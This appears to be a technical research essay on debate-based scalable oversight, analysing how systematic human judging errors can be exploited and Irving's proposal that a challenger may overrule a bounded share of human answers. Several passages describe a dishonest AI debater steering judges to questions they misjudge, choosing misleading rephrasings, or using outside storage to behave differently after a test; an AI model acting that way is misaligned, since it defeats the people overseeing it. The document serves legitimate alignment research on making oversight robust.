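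The method gives a wrong result only when one of the two inputs is 40, which happens for *r* = 0 and *r* = 40. That is 2 of the 101 possible choices, or twice P's error rate. In general, if P is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, it is wrong about *r* with probability ε, because *r* is random. It is also wrong about *x* + *r* with probability ε, because *x* + *r* is equally random for any fixed *x*. Each attempt therefore fails with probability at most 2ε, even though the two inputs are related.

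The corrector then repeats the attempt with new random numbers and takes the most common result. When ε is 1%, five attempts bring the chance of a wrong result below one in 10,000. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong (2026), in *Randomness and Computation*, prove that this works for programs that are wrong on up to an eighth of inputs, where each attempt succeeds at least three quarters of the time.

This bound holds for every *x* and every placement of P's errors, even if an opponent who knows *x* chooses the placement. The opponent must choose the errors before seeing *r*, and the random shift moves the question away from *x*. P's errors may be completely systematic, but the corrector's attempts fail independently, so repetition works again.

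Linear functions are the simplest case. Multiplication needs four calls to P, because the corrector splits both factors at random and adds the four partial products. Warmbrand gives a version that tolerates errors on a sixteenth of the inputs. It takes 12 ln(1/β) rounds to reduce the chance of failure to β, or 56 rounds for a 1% chance.

*Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) presents Richard Lipton's extension of the method to polynomials in many variables. To find the value of a polynomial of degree *n* at *x*, the corrector draws a line through *x* in a random direction, runs P on *n* + 1 other points on the line, and calculates the value at *x* from the results. The error bound grows from 2ε to (*n* + 1)ε, so a higher degree requires a more accurate program. The method covers functions that are very hard to compute, such as the permanent,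 a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs.

These functions are all random self-reducible. *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) informally describes this as the ability to compute a function efficiently at any input from its values at one or more random inputs. The survey *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains the connection with error-correcting codes, which protect data by spreading each piece of information over many symbols. We can think of the full table of *f*'s values as an encoded message and a faulty program as a damaged copy of it. Self-correction recovers one entry by reading only a few others.

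### What rephrasing can and cannot replace

Legal judgement has no known structure of this kind. Nobody can add a random passage to passage 612, ask a lawyer about the sum, and subtract the answer about the random passage. Chen and colleagues have a protocol for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, and they note that any yes-or-no database can be extended to such a polynomial. A computer can calculate the extra values from the database, but calculating them for a lawyer would require first knowing all the lawyer's answers.

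Rephrasing is the nearest substitute. If M asks about passage 87 without its confusing double negative, the lawyers judge it correctly. If the lawyers misjudged 10% of each passage's many equivalent wordings, a majority vote over three randomly chosen wordings would be wrong only 2.8% of the time, whichever passage M asks about. For errors that come from wording, this works like self-correction.

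But the calculation assumes that lawyers misjudge only a small fraction of the wordings of each passage. Suppose they instead misjudge every wording of 10% of the passages, perhaps because they misunderstand the underlying law. Their overall error rate is still 10%, but rephrasing doesn't reduce it, because a reworded question is still about the same passage. Linear functions don't need this assumption, because the random shift turns a question about any input into questions about random inputs.

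Rephrasing also has to preserve the right answer. The comma in passage 612 extends the limit on liability to fraud, and the lawyers will object to a rephrasing that makes this explicit. But if the rephraser misses the comma and writes a harmless version, the lawyers will approve something the contract doesn't say. The person or AI system that does the rephrasing therefore already has to understand the passage better than the lawyers do. If that system is Alice, she can choose harmless versions on purpose.

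*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* states that M has to ask different questions to get past systematic errors. A commenter on the post asks which questions have arguments that would survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offers a pessimistic analogy. Suppose an oracle answers whether computer programs will ever stop, and we want to know about one particular program. The questions that bear on that program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so the oracle could be wrong about every one of them and still have a very low error rate.

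The same comment thread raises the problem of measuring ε when nobody has the true answers. For linear functions, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld also solved this. Their self-tester picks random *x* and *y* and checks whether P(*x*) + P(*y*) equals P(*x* + *y*). Rubinfeld and Rawangwong state that if this check fails on a fraction δ of pairs, and δ is below 2/9, then P agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction δ of inputs. This guarantee can fail once δ reaches 2/9. They give an example that fails the check on only 2/9 of pairs but differs from the nearest linear function on two thirds of inputs.

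Even a perfect score shows only that P is close to some linear function, which may be the wrong one. For example, a program that always returns 0 passes every check. To rule this out for remainders, Warmbrand also tests whether P's answer goes up by 1 when the input does. This test relies on something we already know about *f*. We could similarly check whether lawyers give compatible answers to related questions about a contract. If they don't, some of the answers are wrong. But lawyers who all misread the comma in the same way could pass every such check, and we would need an independent fact about the contract to find the mistake.

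Chen and colleagues expect that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, but they have no formal model of when it does and leave the theory as an open problem. They also ask for experiments to find out which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

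## Where the errors are allowed to fall

An ε-robust M reaches the right verdict as long as at most a fraction ε of the answers it receives are wrong. To rely on this, we need a reason to think people stay within that limit. If the reason is that "lawyers are wrong at most 1% of the time", we also have to specify which questions we are counting and what determines where the mistakes fall, because the same lawyers can have an error rate of 1% by one count and almost 100% by another.

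### Claim G

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving calls the assumption about people Claim G. Let μ be a probability distribution over questions. Claim G holds if people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ:

P[H(*x*) ≠ H\*(*x*)] ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

We don't know which questions people get wrong. If we knew, for example, that lawyers keep misreading double negatives, we could reword the questions or train the lawyers. Irving leaves known errors to remedies like these.

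Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and usable in proofs, but it is hard to get all three. The assumption that lawyers are usually right in their daily work is plausible and testable, but we can infer little from it about their accuracy on questions that an AI system has chosen. Proofs would be easy if lawyers were right 99% of the time on any question an AI system asked them, but we have no good reason to believe that.

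The formula also leaves two choices implicit. The first is when to count a question as wrong. Lawyers disagree, so we need a rule, such as counting it when most lawyers would misjudge it. The second is what counts as part of the question, which has to include everything the lawyer sees. A commenter on Irving's post points out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push the mistakes in a chosen direction. If Bob introduces passage 87 with a misleading argument, the lawyer faces a different question than if the passage appeared alone, and may be much more likely to get it wrong.

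### Three ways of counting

Suppose lawyers' only error is mistaking certain double negatives for faults, and passages containing them make up 1% of ordinary contracts. If μ is the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, Claim G holds with ε = 1%.

Suppose Alice defends ordinary contracts of 1,000 passages. Almost every contract contains at least one of these double negatives, so a trained Bob points to one almost every time. The lawyers are then wrong almost 100% of the time on the induced distribution, which is the set of questions that reach people once the debaters have learned to win.

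People can also seem more accurate on the induced distribution than they are. Suppose the lawyers' only mistake is to overlook harmful commas, and Alice puts one in every contract she drafts. Bob learns in training not to challenge those passages, so the lawyers correctly answer every question they receive, and every bad contract passes. A low error rate on debated questions is therefore not enough, because people also have to be right about the questions Bob would raise if he could count on a correct answer.

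The third way is to count errors over a single run of M, as Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues do. This amounts to a separate Claim G for each contract, in which μ picks one of M's questions about that contract at random. The error rate is 1% for an average contract but 30% for one that Alice fills with 300 confusing double negatives.

Buhl and colleagues assume that human input is reliable enough over "the relevant distribution of human-judged queries", which in their safety case means the questions that debate training produces. They also use the letter ε, but for the share of the AI system's own answers that are wrong, not the share of human answers. The system's share could be low even with poor judges, if their errors rarely affected its rewards, and failed training could make it high even with good judges.

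In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) assume a limit on the chance of a mistake in each round, whatever has happened in the conversation so far, without choosing a distribution. They note that earlier proofs treat human judgements as defining what is correct, whereas in their model a person carries out the checks and may make mistakes. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

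For example, suppose a randomised check passes a false claim at most half the time, and the person carries it out wrongly at most 1% of the time. A false claim then survives each round with probability at most 51%, and all five rounds with probability at most 3.5%. A true claim that the AI system defends properly survives all five at least 95% of the time. If the person errs up to 10% of the time, the five-round bounds become 7.8% and 59%.

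The limit has to hold after every possible conversation because the AI system's answers can steer the person's next question. If the system can steer a lawyer to passage 612, the next answer is certain to be wrong and the limit no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues allow questions to follow the conversation only if each round also has a fixed chance of using a check that the system cannot steer, such as one picked at random.

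### From ordinary questions to debated ones

We may have evidence about how lawyers do on ordinary questions and want to know how they will do in debates. The answer depends on how far the debaters shift the mix of questions. Suppose no question is more than *K* times as likely in debates as under μ. (This *K* has nothing to do with the Lipschitz constant.) Let *B* be the set of questions that people get wrong, and let ν be the induced distribution. Then

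ν(*B*) = Σ ν(*x*) ≤ Σ *K* · μ(*x*) = *K* · μ(*B*) ≤ *K*ε,

where both sums run over the questions in *B*. The error rate in debates is at most *K* times the ordinary one.

With an ordinary error rate of 1%, the limit is 5% for *K* = 5 and 20% for *K* = 20. For *K* = 100 it is 100%, which rules nothing out. We cannot lower the limit without knowing more about the errors, because debaters can reach it by making every question in *B* exactly *K* times as common and all other questions rarer.

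Bob's choice alone can make *K* large. If he picks one passage from an ordinary contract of 1,000 passages, a given wording can be up to 1,000 times as likely to come up in the debate as in a random draw. It can't be more likely than that, because Bob can only pick wording that is in the contract. The bound is therefore informative only if lawyers misjudge fewer than one ordinary passage in 1,000. If Alice also writes 100 ordinary drafts of each passage and keeps the one she likes best, the limit on *K* rises to 100,000.

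Training removes even this limit, because a trained Alice can directly produce a wording that people would almost never write. If a wording never occurs under μ, no finite *K* bounds the ratio. Even so, if the ratio stays below *K* except on questions that make up a share η of the debates, the error rate is at most *K*ε + η, which is 8% when *K* = 5, ε = 1% and η = 3%.

*K* is also hard to estimate because we would need to compare the probabilities of individual questions, and comparing broad categories can be misleading. Suppose liability clauses make up 10% of ordinary questions and 20% of debated ones, and lawyers misread a tenth of these clauses. If the debaters choose only liability clauses that lawyers misread, those clauses become 20 times as common and the error rate rises from 1% to 20%, even though liability clauses as a whole are only twice as common.

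Irving points out that we always know the induced distribution, because we can observe what the trained debaters ask. We can collect as many of these questions as we like without anyone answering them. But this distribution exists only after training, and further training changes it. People have the most experience with questions from the natural distribution, but we may not know that distribution well enough to sample from it. For a single run, we can list M's questions in advance if M fixes them all at the start. If later questions depend on earlier answers, the list may depend on the errors we want to count.

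Knowing the distribution doesn't establish Claim G, because we would still need the right answers to a sample of its questions.

### Who places the errors

Fixing μ and ε does not determine which questions people get wrong. Suppose 10,000 contracts each produce 1,000 different questions, and μ is uniform over all ten million. Every passage is sound, and M accepts a contract if the lawyers approve at least 950 of its passages. An error rate of 1% means 100,000 wrong answers.

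If the errors fall at random, each contract gets about ten, and practically none gets the 51 needed to reverse its verdict. If an opponent places the errors before knowing which contract is under review, 100,000 errors are enough to reverse 1,960 verdicts, just under a fifth of them, so a contract then picked at random is probably safe. But if the opponent knows which contract is under review, they can make every answer about it wrong, because its 1,000 questions are only 0.01% of the total.

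People don't arrange their mistakes to suit an opponent, and the lawyers' errors are in place before Alice drafts anything. But if Alice knows where the errors are and chooses the contract, she can pick one of the 1,960, which has the same effect as placing the errors herself. The commenter who compared human judgement to an oracle for halting programs asked Irving whether Bob chooses which answers to corrupt after seeing the question under debate.

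Random errors are much easier to handle if asking a question again gives a fresh chance of a correct answer. In *Computing with noisy information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues study procedures in which each answer is wrong with a constant probability, and give tight bounds on the number of questions needed for tasks such as searching and sorting. Finding one object among a million takes 20 yes-or-no questions when every answer is correct. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, simply asking each question nine times and taking the majority answer finds the object with a probability of about 98%.

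### Lying in Twenty Questions

Mathematicians have worked out exactly how much more damage an opponent can do when the rules allow more freedom. *Three Thresholds for a Liar* (Spencer and Winkler, 1992) analyses a version of Twenty Questions in which some answers may be lies. *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1992) calls the players Paul and Carole. Carole thinks of one of *N* objects, and Paul must identify it with certainty by asking *Q* yes-or-no questions of any kind. Carole may lie in at most a fraction *r* of her answers.

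The largest fraction of lies that Paul can cope with depends on the rules:

| Rule | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Carole sees all the questions before she answers any | 1/4 |
| Carole answers each question before she hears the next, and only the total number of lies counts | 1/3 |
| The same, but lies may never exceed a fraction *r* of the answers given so far | 1/2 |

Below the threshold, Paul can win with a number of questions proportional to log *N*. Above it, he cannot guarantee a win however many questions he asks, unless *N* is small.

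For each object, Carole can count how many of her answers would be lies if that object were the correct one. She wins if at least two objects have counts within the limit at the end, because Paul cannot tell which is correct.

Suppose Carole sees all the questions in advance. If the lists of true answers for two objects differ in at most 2*rQ* places, she can send a list halfway between them, which contains at most *rQ* lies whichever of the two objects Paul is looking for. Paul therefore needs every pair of lists to differ in more than 2*rQ* places. But a yes-or-no question divides the *N* objects into two groups and separates at most *N*²/4 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, which is barely more than half when *N* is large. Some pair must therefore differ on at most barely more than half the questions, so Paul cannot win if *r* is clearly above a quarter.

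Coding theorists know this limit as the Plotkin bound. It applies when messages travel in only one direction. *Binary Codes with Resilience Beyond 1/4 via Interaction* describes a code that tolerates more errors than any one-way code by having the receiver send back a single message, which makes up less than 2% of the total communication.

Carole can still win by lying in up to a third of her answers, even if she has to answer as she goes. Suppose there are 30 questions, 10 allowed lies and three objects. Each object has a tally of the answers that would be lies if it were the chosen object. Carole always gives an answer that is true for at least two of the objects, so each question adds a point to at most one tally. If one object reaches 11 points, it is ruled out, and the other two can finish with at most 19 points between them. From then on, she adds any new point to the lower of their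 two tallies. Both objects finish with 10 points or fewer, so the questioner can't tell which one was chosen.

If fewer than a third of Carole's answers may be lies, Paul can win by repeatedly halving the set of possibilities. Whenever three answers cannot all be true, he discards them and goes back a step. At least one of the three was a lie, so each lie wastes at most three questions, and Carole uses up her lies while Paul still has questions left. With the strategy that Dhagat and colleagues describe, finding one object among a million takes about 160 questions if up to a quarter of the answers may be lies, 400 if the limit is 30%, and 4,000 if it is 33%.

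The running limit prevents Carole from lying early and making up for it with true answers later. If *r* is below one half, her first answer has to be true. Suppose the limit is 40% and she has told the truth 30 times. If Paul repeats one question, she can lie at most 20 times in a row, so 21 identical answers must be true. Spencer and Winkler prove that Paul can do much better than repetition. If *r* is one half, though, Carole can keep two objects' tallies level by adding to each in turn.

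These thresholds depend on Paul being able to ask any question. His best questions combine many facts, such as whether the number of faulty passages among a particular 500 is even. A lawyer would have to read all 500 to answer that. Dhagat and colleagues also study a game in which each question concerns a single fact. In that game, Paul's tolerance for lies shrinks as the number of facts grows.

Suppose Paul wants to know which of 1,000 passages are sound and can ask about only one at a time. If he submits all his questions in advance, some passage gets at most a thousandth of them. Carole can answer "yes" to half of the questions about that passage and "no" to the other half, so Paul cannot tell whether it is sound, and she has lied in at most 0.05% of her answers. If Paul can choose his questions as he goes, he can stop asking about a passage once enough answers agree, but he can still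 tolerate lies in only about 0.1% of the answers.

The tolerable fraction of wrong answers has fallen from a quarter or a third to 0.1% or less, because the questions no longer overlap. The same limit applies to an M that asks lawyers about each of 1,000 passages separately.

### An oracle on a noisy line

At the other extreme, a verifier can sometimes succeed even when nearly all the messages are false. *The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990; first presented in 1988) considers a verifier with modest computing power who consults a trustworthy oracle with unlimited computing power. An adversary interferes with the line between them. The fairness condition requires that a non-negligible share of the messages arrive unaltered, although the verifier doesn't know which ones. If 1% of the answers arrive intact at random, asking the same question 459 times gives a 99% chance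 of receiving at least one right answer.

The verifier then has to find the right answer among the false ones. Feige and colleagues describe an equivalent setting with several oracles, at least one of them honest, and compare it to two lawyers arguing before a judge with little time. Suppose the question is which player can force a win from some position in a board game. If two oracles disagree, the verifier makes them play from that position against each other. The one who told the truth can always win, and the verifier only has to know the rules.

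The verifier's task is harder when messages arrive without names, because a cheating oracle can back the right player and then suggest a losing move. The verifier therefore keeps all the suggested moves in a table and lets every oracle reply to them. Feige and colleagues prove that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input.

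They also prove that the verifier can decide no more questions than this, even with secret random choices, if the adversary sees each true message before sending a false one. As in Twenty Questions, the result depends on who has to commit first. If the adversary had to go first, the oracle could choose a message that gives the right answer when the verifier combines it with the adversary's messages, so the verifier could decide any question.

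The method tolerates so much interference because one honest oracle can expose the others. Debate relies on the same idea, assuming that one of the two AI systems is honest. But the fairness condition is the wrong assumption for the person who judges the last step. If fifteen lawyers all miss the comma in passage 612, asking again never produces the one right answer the method needs.

### What each guarantee assumes

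Protocols differ in whether they limit errors on average or on every question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a protocol in which Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. The protocol requires a stable argument, in which small changes in these probabilities have little effect on the original claim. Even then, an honest Bob is guaranteed to win only on average over the questions debated, so Alice may still win with false claims on a few of them. This is a problem if someone can choose which questions come up.

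The protocol by Li and colleagues covers the same class of problems, but its guarantee holds for each question separately. It limits fractional block sensitivity, which measures how easily a few hidden errors can change a result. Li and colleagues describe ε-robustness as a special case in which every answer has equal weight. Their condition allows unequal weights, so an error about which law governs a contract can count for more than an error about one clause.

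Robustness, stability and sensitivity are properties of the computation or the argument, so each has to be combined with an assumption about people, such as Claim G.

| Assumption | What it says | Can we check it? | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim G on natural questions | People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions they normally meet | Only if we can sample these questions and find the right answers | Irving's protocol, if μ is the natural distribution |
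| Claim G on induced questions | People are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions that trained debaters raise | Sampling is easy, but we still need the right answers, and further training changes the questions | Irving's protocol, if μ is the induced distribution; the safety case by Buhl and colleagues makes a similar assumption |
| Limited shift in questions | No question is more than *K* times as likely in debates as in ordinary work | Roughly, for broad categories, which can hide large shifts | Anyone who uses ordinary error rates to predict errors in debates |
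| Lipschitz condition | A small shift in the probability of every answer has little effect on M's verdict | By analysing M | Doubly-efficient debate with random answers |
| ε-robustness on every input | Changing a fraction ε of the answers never changes M's output | By proof for some simple computations; borderline inputs often violate it | Chen and colleagues |
| ε-robustness on one input | The same, but only for the input under review | Exactly for a majority vote whose answers we know; otherwise it may require running M | Guan and colleagues |
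| Stability | Small changes in the probabilities of subclaims have little effect on the main claim | Partly: Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer where stability fails | Prover-estimator debate |
| Bounded fractional block sensitivity | A few hidden errors cannot easily change the result of any step | Yes, Bob can challenge a fragile step during the debate | Li and colleagues |
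| Bounded error in each round | The chance that a person carries out the next check wrongly stays below a limit, whatever came before | Each application has to justify its own limit | Zhang and colleagues |
| Fairness condition | Enough messages arrive intact for repetition to produce a right answer | Not from the messages alone; it fails for systematic human error | Feige and colleagues |

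## Letting the challenger overrule a bounded share of answers

In the debates described so far, Bob loses whenever he is right and the lawyers are wrong, so he learns not to raise such points. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes letting Bob overrule people on a small share of questions. Bob can then defeat a false claim that people would have accepted, but Alice can no longer successfully defend a true claim with an argument that depends on only a few answers.

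### The rule

Bob chooses a classifier R, a function that marks each possible question as "reject" or "leave alone". Irving gives two rules for it:

- **Rewrite:** when the debate puts a question to people and R rejects that question, Bob may replace their answer with any answer he likes.
- **Infrequent:** R may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.

The ε here is the same as in Claim G, where it limits how often people are wrong on questions from μ. In the contract debate, Bob could have R reject the question about passage 612 and write "unsound" himself. Nobody checks whether his answer is true, so he could also have R reject a question about a harmless passage and lie about it.

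### Why false claims fail

Let E be the set of questions that people get wrong, and let M(*a*, H) be the verdict when Alice uses argument *a* and H answers the questions. The guarantee against false claims rests on four premises:

1. Claim G holds, so μ(E) ≤ ε.
2. Bob knows which questions are in E and what their right answers are.
3. If every answer is right, M rejects a false claim whatever Alice argues. In symbols, M(*a*, H\*) rejects for every *a*.
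4. The debate gives the same verdict as running M in full with the answers that people and Bob supply.

Because E has weight at most ε, Bob may set R equal to E. He then correctly answers every question that R rejects, and people already answer the rest correctly. The debate therefore proceeds as if H\* had answered every question, so M rejects the false claim and Bob wins.

This works even if Bob doesn't care about the truth. Training rewards him for winning, and he can win every debate about a false claim by correcting people's errors. If he finds another strategy that also wins those debates, the false claims still fail.

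M doesn't have to be robust either. In the protocols of Chen and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, a few wrong human answers can lead the verifier to accept a false claim if M is fragile. When Bob can overrule human answers, a fragile M makes it harder for Alice to win with true claims, but doesn't help her win with false ones.

### What an honest Alice needs

Bob also has his allowance when the claim is true, and he can use it to replace right answers with wrong ones. He has no reason to correct any errors that hurt Alice. Let H′ be the answers after his rewriting. H′ can differ from H\* on questions in E, where people are wrong, and on questions in R, where Bob may have lied. Each set has a weight of at most ε, so

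μ(E ∪ R) ≤ μ(E) + μ(R) ≤ 2ε.

An honest Alice therefore wins if she has an argument that M would accept even if the right answers to any 2ε fraction of the questions were changed.

Irving's version of the result is that Alice can win if and only if she has an argument robust to an ε-fraction of errors. The two versions agree if his ε counts changes to the answers people actually give. Those answers may already be wrong on a fraction ε of the questions, so up to 2ε of them may be wrong after the changes. An argument that survives a 2ε-fraction of errors is therefore enough for Alice to win, but it isn't always necessary, because people's errors may not harm her argument.

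The client signs the original contract only if all 1,000 passages are sound. If Bob may overrule a single answer, he can stop this contract over the comma in passage 612. But he can also stop every sound contract by calling one good passage unsound, so the protocol never approves any contract.

Suppose the client instead accepts any contract with at least 950 sound passages, and the lawyers' errors and Bob's rewrites each cover at most ten passages. A contract with 949 or fewer sound passages always fails. One with 970 or more always passes, because ten errors and ten rewrites still leave 950. For contracts with 950 to 969 sound passages, the verdict depends on which passages the lawyers get wrong.

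### Alice argues after Bob has chosen

Irving's detailed version of the protocol fixes R before the debate begins, so Alice knows which answers Bob can rewrite before she chooses her argument. She needs an argument that works against whichever R was fixed, which may be easier than finding one that works against every possible R.

Suppose a claim about a contract follows from any one of five past court rulings, but M lets Alice rely on only one. Each ruling raises one question with a weight of 0.5% under μ, and ε is 1%. The lawyers may be wrong about two of the rulings, and Bob can reject the questions about two others. Alice sees this and relies on the fifth. If she had to choose first, Bob would reject the question about the ruling she chose.

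The order of play changes "some argument wins against every R" to "for every R, some argument wins". This doesn't help a dishonest Alice if Bob knows every error people make, because setting R equal to E defeats every argument for a false claim. But it requires more of Bob than if he could wait for Alice's argument, since he would then only have to find the errors in that argument.

### Ten lines of evidence

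Suppose Alice claims that a company has broken a law. She has ten independent records, and M accepts the claim if at least six of them show the violation. People answer one question about each record. Let μ be the uniform distribution over the ten questions and let ε be 10%, so people may be wrong about at most one record and Bob may overrule at most one answer.

| Records that really show the violation | Correct verdict | Verdict from people's answers alone | Verdict if Bob can overrule one answer |
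|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Reject | Accepts if people wrongly count a sixth | Always rejects |
| 6 | Accept | Rejects if people miss one | Accepts only if people wrongly count a seventh |
| 7 | Accept | Always accepts | Rejects if people miss one |
| 8 or more | Accept | Always accepts | Always accepts |

Here Bob's power has the same effect as requiring seven "yes" answers instead of six. For a simple vote like this one, raising the threshold would be easier. Overruling becomes useful when M has many stages or its questions depend on earlier answers, and nobody knows where to add a margin or how large to make it. Bob then has an incentive to find the weak point.

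A claim that fails may still be true. To establish that the company did not break the law, Alice has to defend the opposite claim in a second debate, where Bob can turn a "no" into a "yes". She wins the first debate if people count at least seven records and the second if they count at most four. If they count five or six, she loses both, and we get no answer.

The margin grows quickly with ε. At 20%, people may miss two records and Bob may remove two more, so Alice is sure to win only if all ten show the violation. At 30%, she may lose even then. This matters for the work described in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which includes many tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed.

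The example also depends on the records being independent. Suppose only four show the violation, but three others repeat the same false ledger entry and people believe all three. People count seven, Bob removes one, and Alice wins with six even though her claim is false. People were wrong about 30% of the records, so Claim G did not hold for an ε of 10%, but nobody could tell this from the debate. UK AISI warns that an AI system could make us overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence that look independent but come from one source. Its list of open problems asks whether oversight protocols could be used to settle questions about independence.

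### The halting-oracle objection

Bob's allowance is a share of all the questions in μ, but a debate usually concerns a narrow topic. Wei Dai raised this problem in the comment on Irving's post that compares people to a halting oracle. If the debate is about one program and μ is uniform over all programs, Bob can reject every question relevant to that program and rewrite the answers without exceeding his allowance. Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

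This assumes that Bob chooses R after seeing the question under debate, as in the steps Irving lists. In his reply in the thread, Irving discusses how to set ε, which Wei Dai had also asked about, but doesn't address the analogy.

The same thing happens in the earlier example of 10,000 contracts, where μ covers all ten million passages and ε is 1%. Bob can reject every question about the contract under debate and write "unsound" instead, so every contract fails. Since the client requires 950 sound passages, Alice can win with at most 50 wrong answers about a contract in which all 1,000 passages are sound, counting people's errors and Bob's rewrites together. That requires an ε of one in 400,000, so lawyers may be wrong about only 25 passages in all 10,000 contracts.

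A claim escapes the objection only if the questions supporting it have much more total weight than Bob can reject. Linear functions meet this condition, but legal judgement is not known to. Self-correction computes any value of a linear function from the answers about two random inputs, so every input is relevant to every claim. People's errors and Bob's rewrites together affect at most a 2ε fraction of the inputs, so each attempt fails with probability at most 4ε. The method therefore works for ε up to 1/16, if Bob fixes R before anyone draws the random inputs.

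We could instead count errors over the contract under debate alone, so that Bob could reject only ten of its 1,000 passages. This would answer the objection, but only by making a much stronger assumption about people, because Claim G would have to hold for every contract separately, however Alice had worded it.

A third possibility is to make Bob choose R before he learns which contract is under debate. He can still set R equal to E, because people's errors are the same whichever contract comes up. If the lawyers approve every passage, his 100,000 rewrites can stop at most 1,960 of the 10,000 contracts, as in the earlier calculation.

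But this gives Bob an incentive to ignore bad contracts. Suppose 1,000 of the contracts are bad, each with 100 unsound passages that the lawyers approve. Bob wins 1,000 debates if he corrects these 100,000 errors, but 1,960 if he spreads the same number of rewrites over any 1,960 contracts, good or bad. If Bob is trained only to win, he may therefore let many of the bad contracts through. When he sees the contract first, he doesn't face this choice and can use his whole allowance on it.

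### A saved copy of Bob

R is too large to write down. It needs a decision for every question that could come up, and even if questions were only 100 characters long, with 26 letters and a space, there would be more than 10¹⁴³ of them. Bob cannot state such a list as his opening move, and the verifier could not read it. Irving therefore suggests using a saved copy of Bob as the classifier, in the same way that cross-examination uses separate copies of the debaters:

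1. Start with the question under debate.
2. Save Bob's internal state. This saved copy is called Cliff.
3. To find out whether R rejects a question, ask Cliff. Restore Cliff to the saved state before each new question.
4. Draw questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many of them.
5. Run the debate between Alice and Bob, and let Bob set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

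Alice and Bob both act after Cliff's state is fixed, so they know what Cliff will do. Resetting Cliff makes R a fixed rule. Without the reset, Cliff could reject few questions during the test and many during the debate, or treat the same question differently at two points in the argument. Guan and colleagues, whose protocols also return a model to an earlier state, point out that soundness fails if the model has outside storage that isn't restored with it. Cliff could use such storage to record that the test was over.

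Irving doesn't say how many questions the test needs, but we can estimate it. Suppose ε is 1%, and we want to pass a Cliff who rejects 1% of questions and fail one who rejects 2%. Out of 3,500 questions, the first would reject about 35 and the second about 70. If we fail any Cliff who rejects more than 50, the chance of a mistake is below 1% in both cases. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/ε, so an ε of 0.1% needs about 35,000. Only Cliff answers them, so the test uses no human time.

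Telling 1% from 1.1% with the same confidence would take more than 200,000 questions. With the smaller test, a Cliff who rejects nearly 2% of questions might pass. To be safe, Alice needs an argument that still holds if 3ε of the answers change, because Bob may rewrite up to 2ε and people may be wrong on another ε.

Taking more samples doesn't resolve Wei Dai's objection. If questions about the topic under debate almost never come up under μ, Cliff can reject all of them and still pass the test. The test also requires us to sample from μ, which may be impossible if μ is the natural distribution.

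### Planning ahead

Cliff considers each question with no memory of the others. This would be enough if Cliff could recognise exactly the questions that people get wrong, because Claim G would keep the number of rejections within the limit. A less accurate Cliff can easily exceed it. Suppose the limit is 1%, people are wrong about 1% of questions, and Cliff recognises 95% of those. Rejecting them uses 0.95 percentage points of the limit, which leaves room to reject only about one in 2,000 of the questions that people get right. If Cliff wrongly rejects 2% of them, total rejections reach nearly 3% and Bob fails the test.

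Bob could save his allowance for the errors that matter in this debate. But Cliff's state is fixed before Alice argues, so Bob would have to anticipate the arguments she might use and the questions they would lead to. Irving acknowledges that this could be very hard.

He suggests it may be possible to build Cliff in stages as the debate moves down the tree of questions. In the contract, Bob could first divide his allowance among the 40 clauses. If the debate then turned to clause 7, he could divide that clause's share among its 25 passages without considering the rest of the contract.

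Irving doesn't know how to make this work, because people may be asked the same question in different branches of the tree. For example, suppose the validity of every clause depends on whether English law governs the contract. Bob might reject this question in his plan for clause 7 but not in his plan for clause 8. R would then give two different decisions about the same question, and we couldn't tell how much of the allowance it had used.

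Shared questions also complicate other results about debate. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of human answers a debate needs, but they have to assume that every leaf of the tree has a different question. If all the leaves had the same question, a single answer could settle the whole tree.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The guarantee also assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. If they don't, Irving expects the protocol to account only for sets of errors that have an efficient description. For example, "people misread double negatives" is a short description that covers any number of passages. But if people were wrong about an arbitrary 100,000 of ten million passages, recording which ones would take about 100 kilobytes, and the list would grow with the number of possible questions.

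This limit protects an honest Alice from some of Bob's attacks. It may also let a dishonest Alice win with a harmful passage that people misjudge and that Bob cannot efficiently recognise. If μ gives the whole contract little weight, Bob can still stop her by rejecting every question about it, since that rule is easy to describe, but he could do the same to an honest Alice.

When he published the protocol in May 2025, Irving mentioned upcoming work on recursive debate between limited debaters and hoped to combine the two approaches. He suspected that something meaningful could still be proved, but he was not confident. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* appeared in June and deals with limited debaters, but in its protocol Bob cannot overrule people. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she says he has misjudged, and a human answer settles the last round. If Bob correctly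 estimates that passage 612 is almost certainly unsound and the lawyers approve it, he does worse than if he had predicted their mistake.

UK AISI lists the missing combination as an open problem, citing Irving's post. It asks for a version of prover-estimator debate in which Bob can block questions that exploit systematic human bias. In some areas of computing, such as error correction, theorems show how to turn an unstable computation into a stable one. Another open problem on the list is whether similar theorems are possible for arguments in ordinary language. If they are, more true claims would have arguments that survive Bob's rewrites, which would help an honest Alice.

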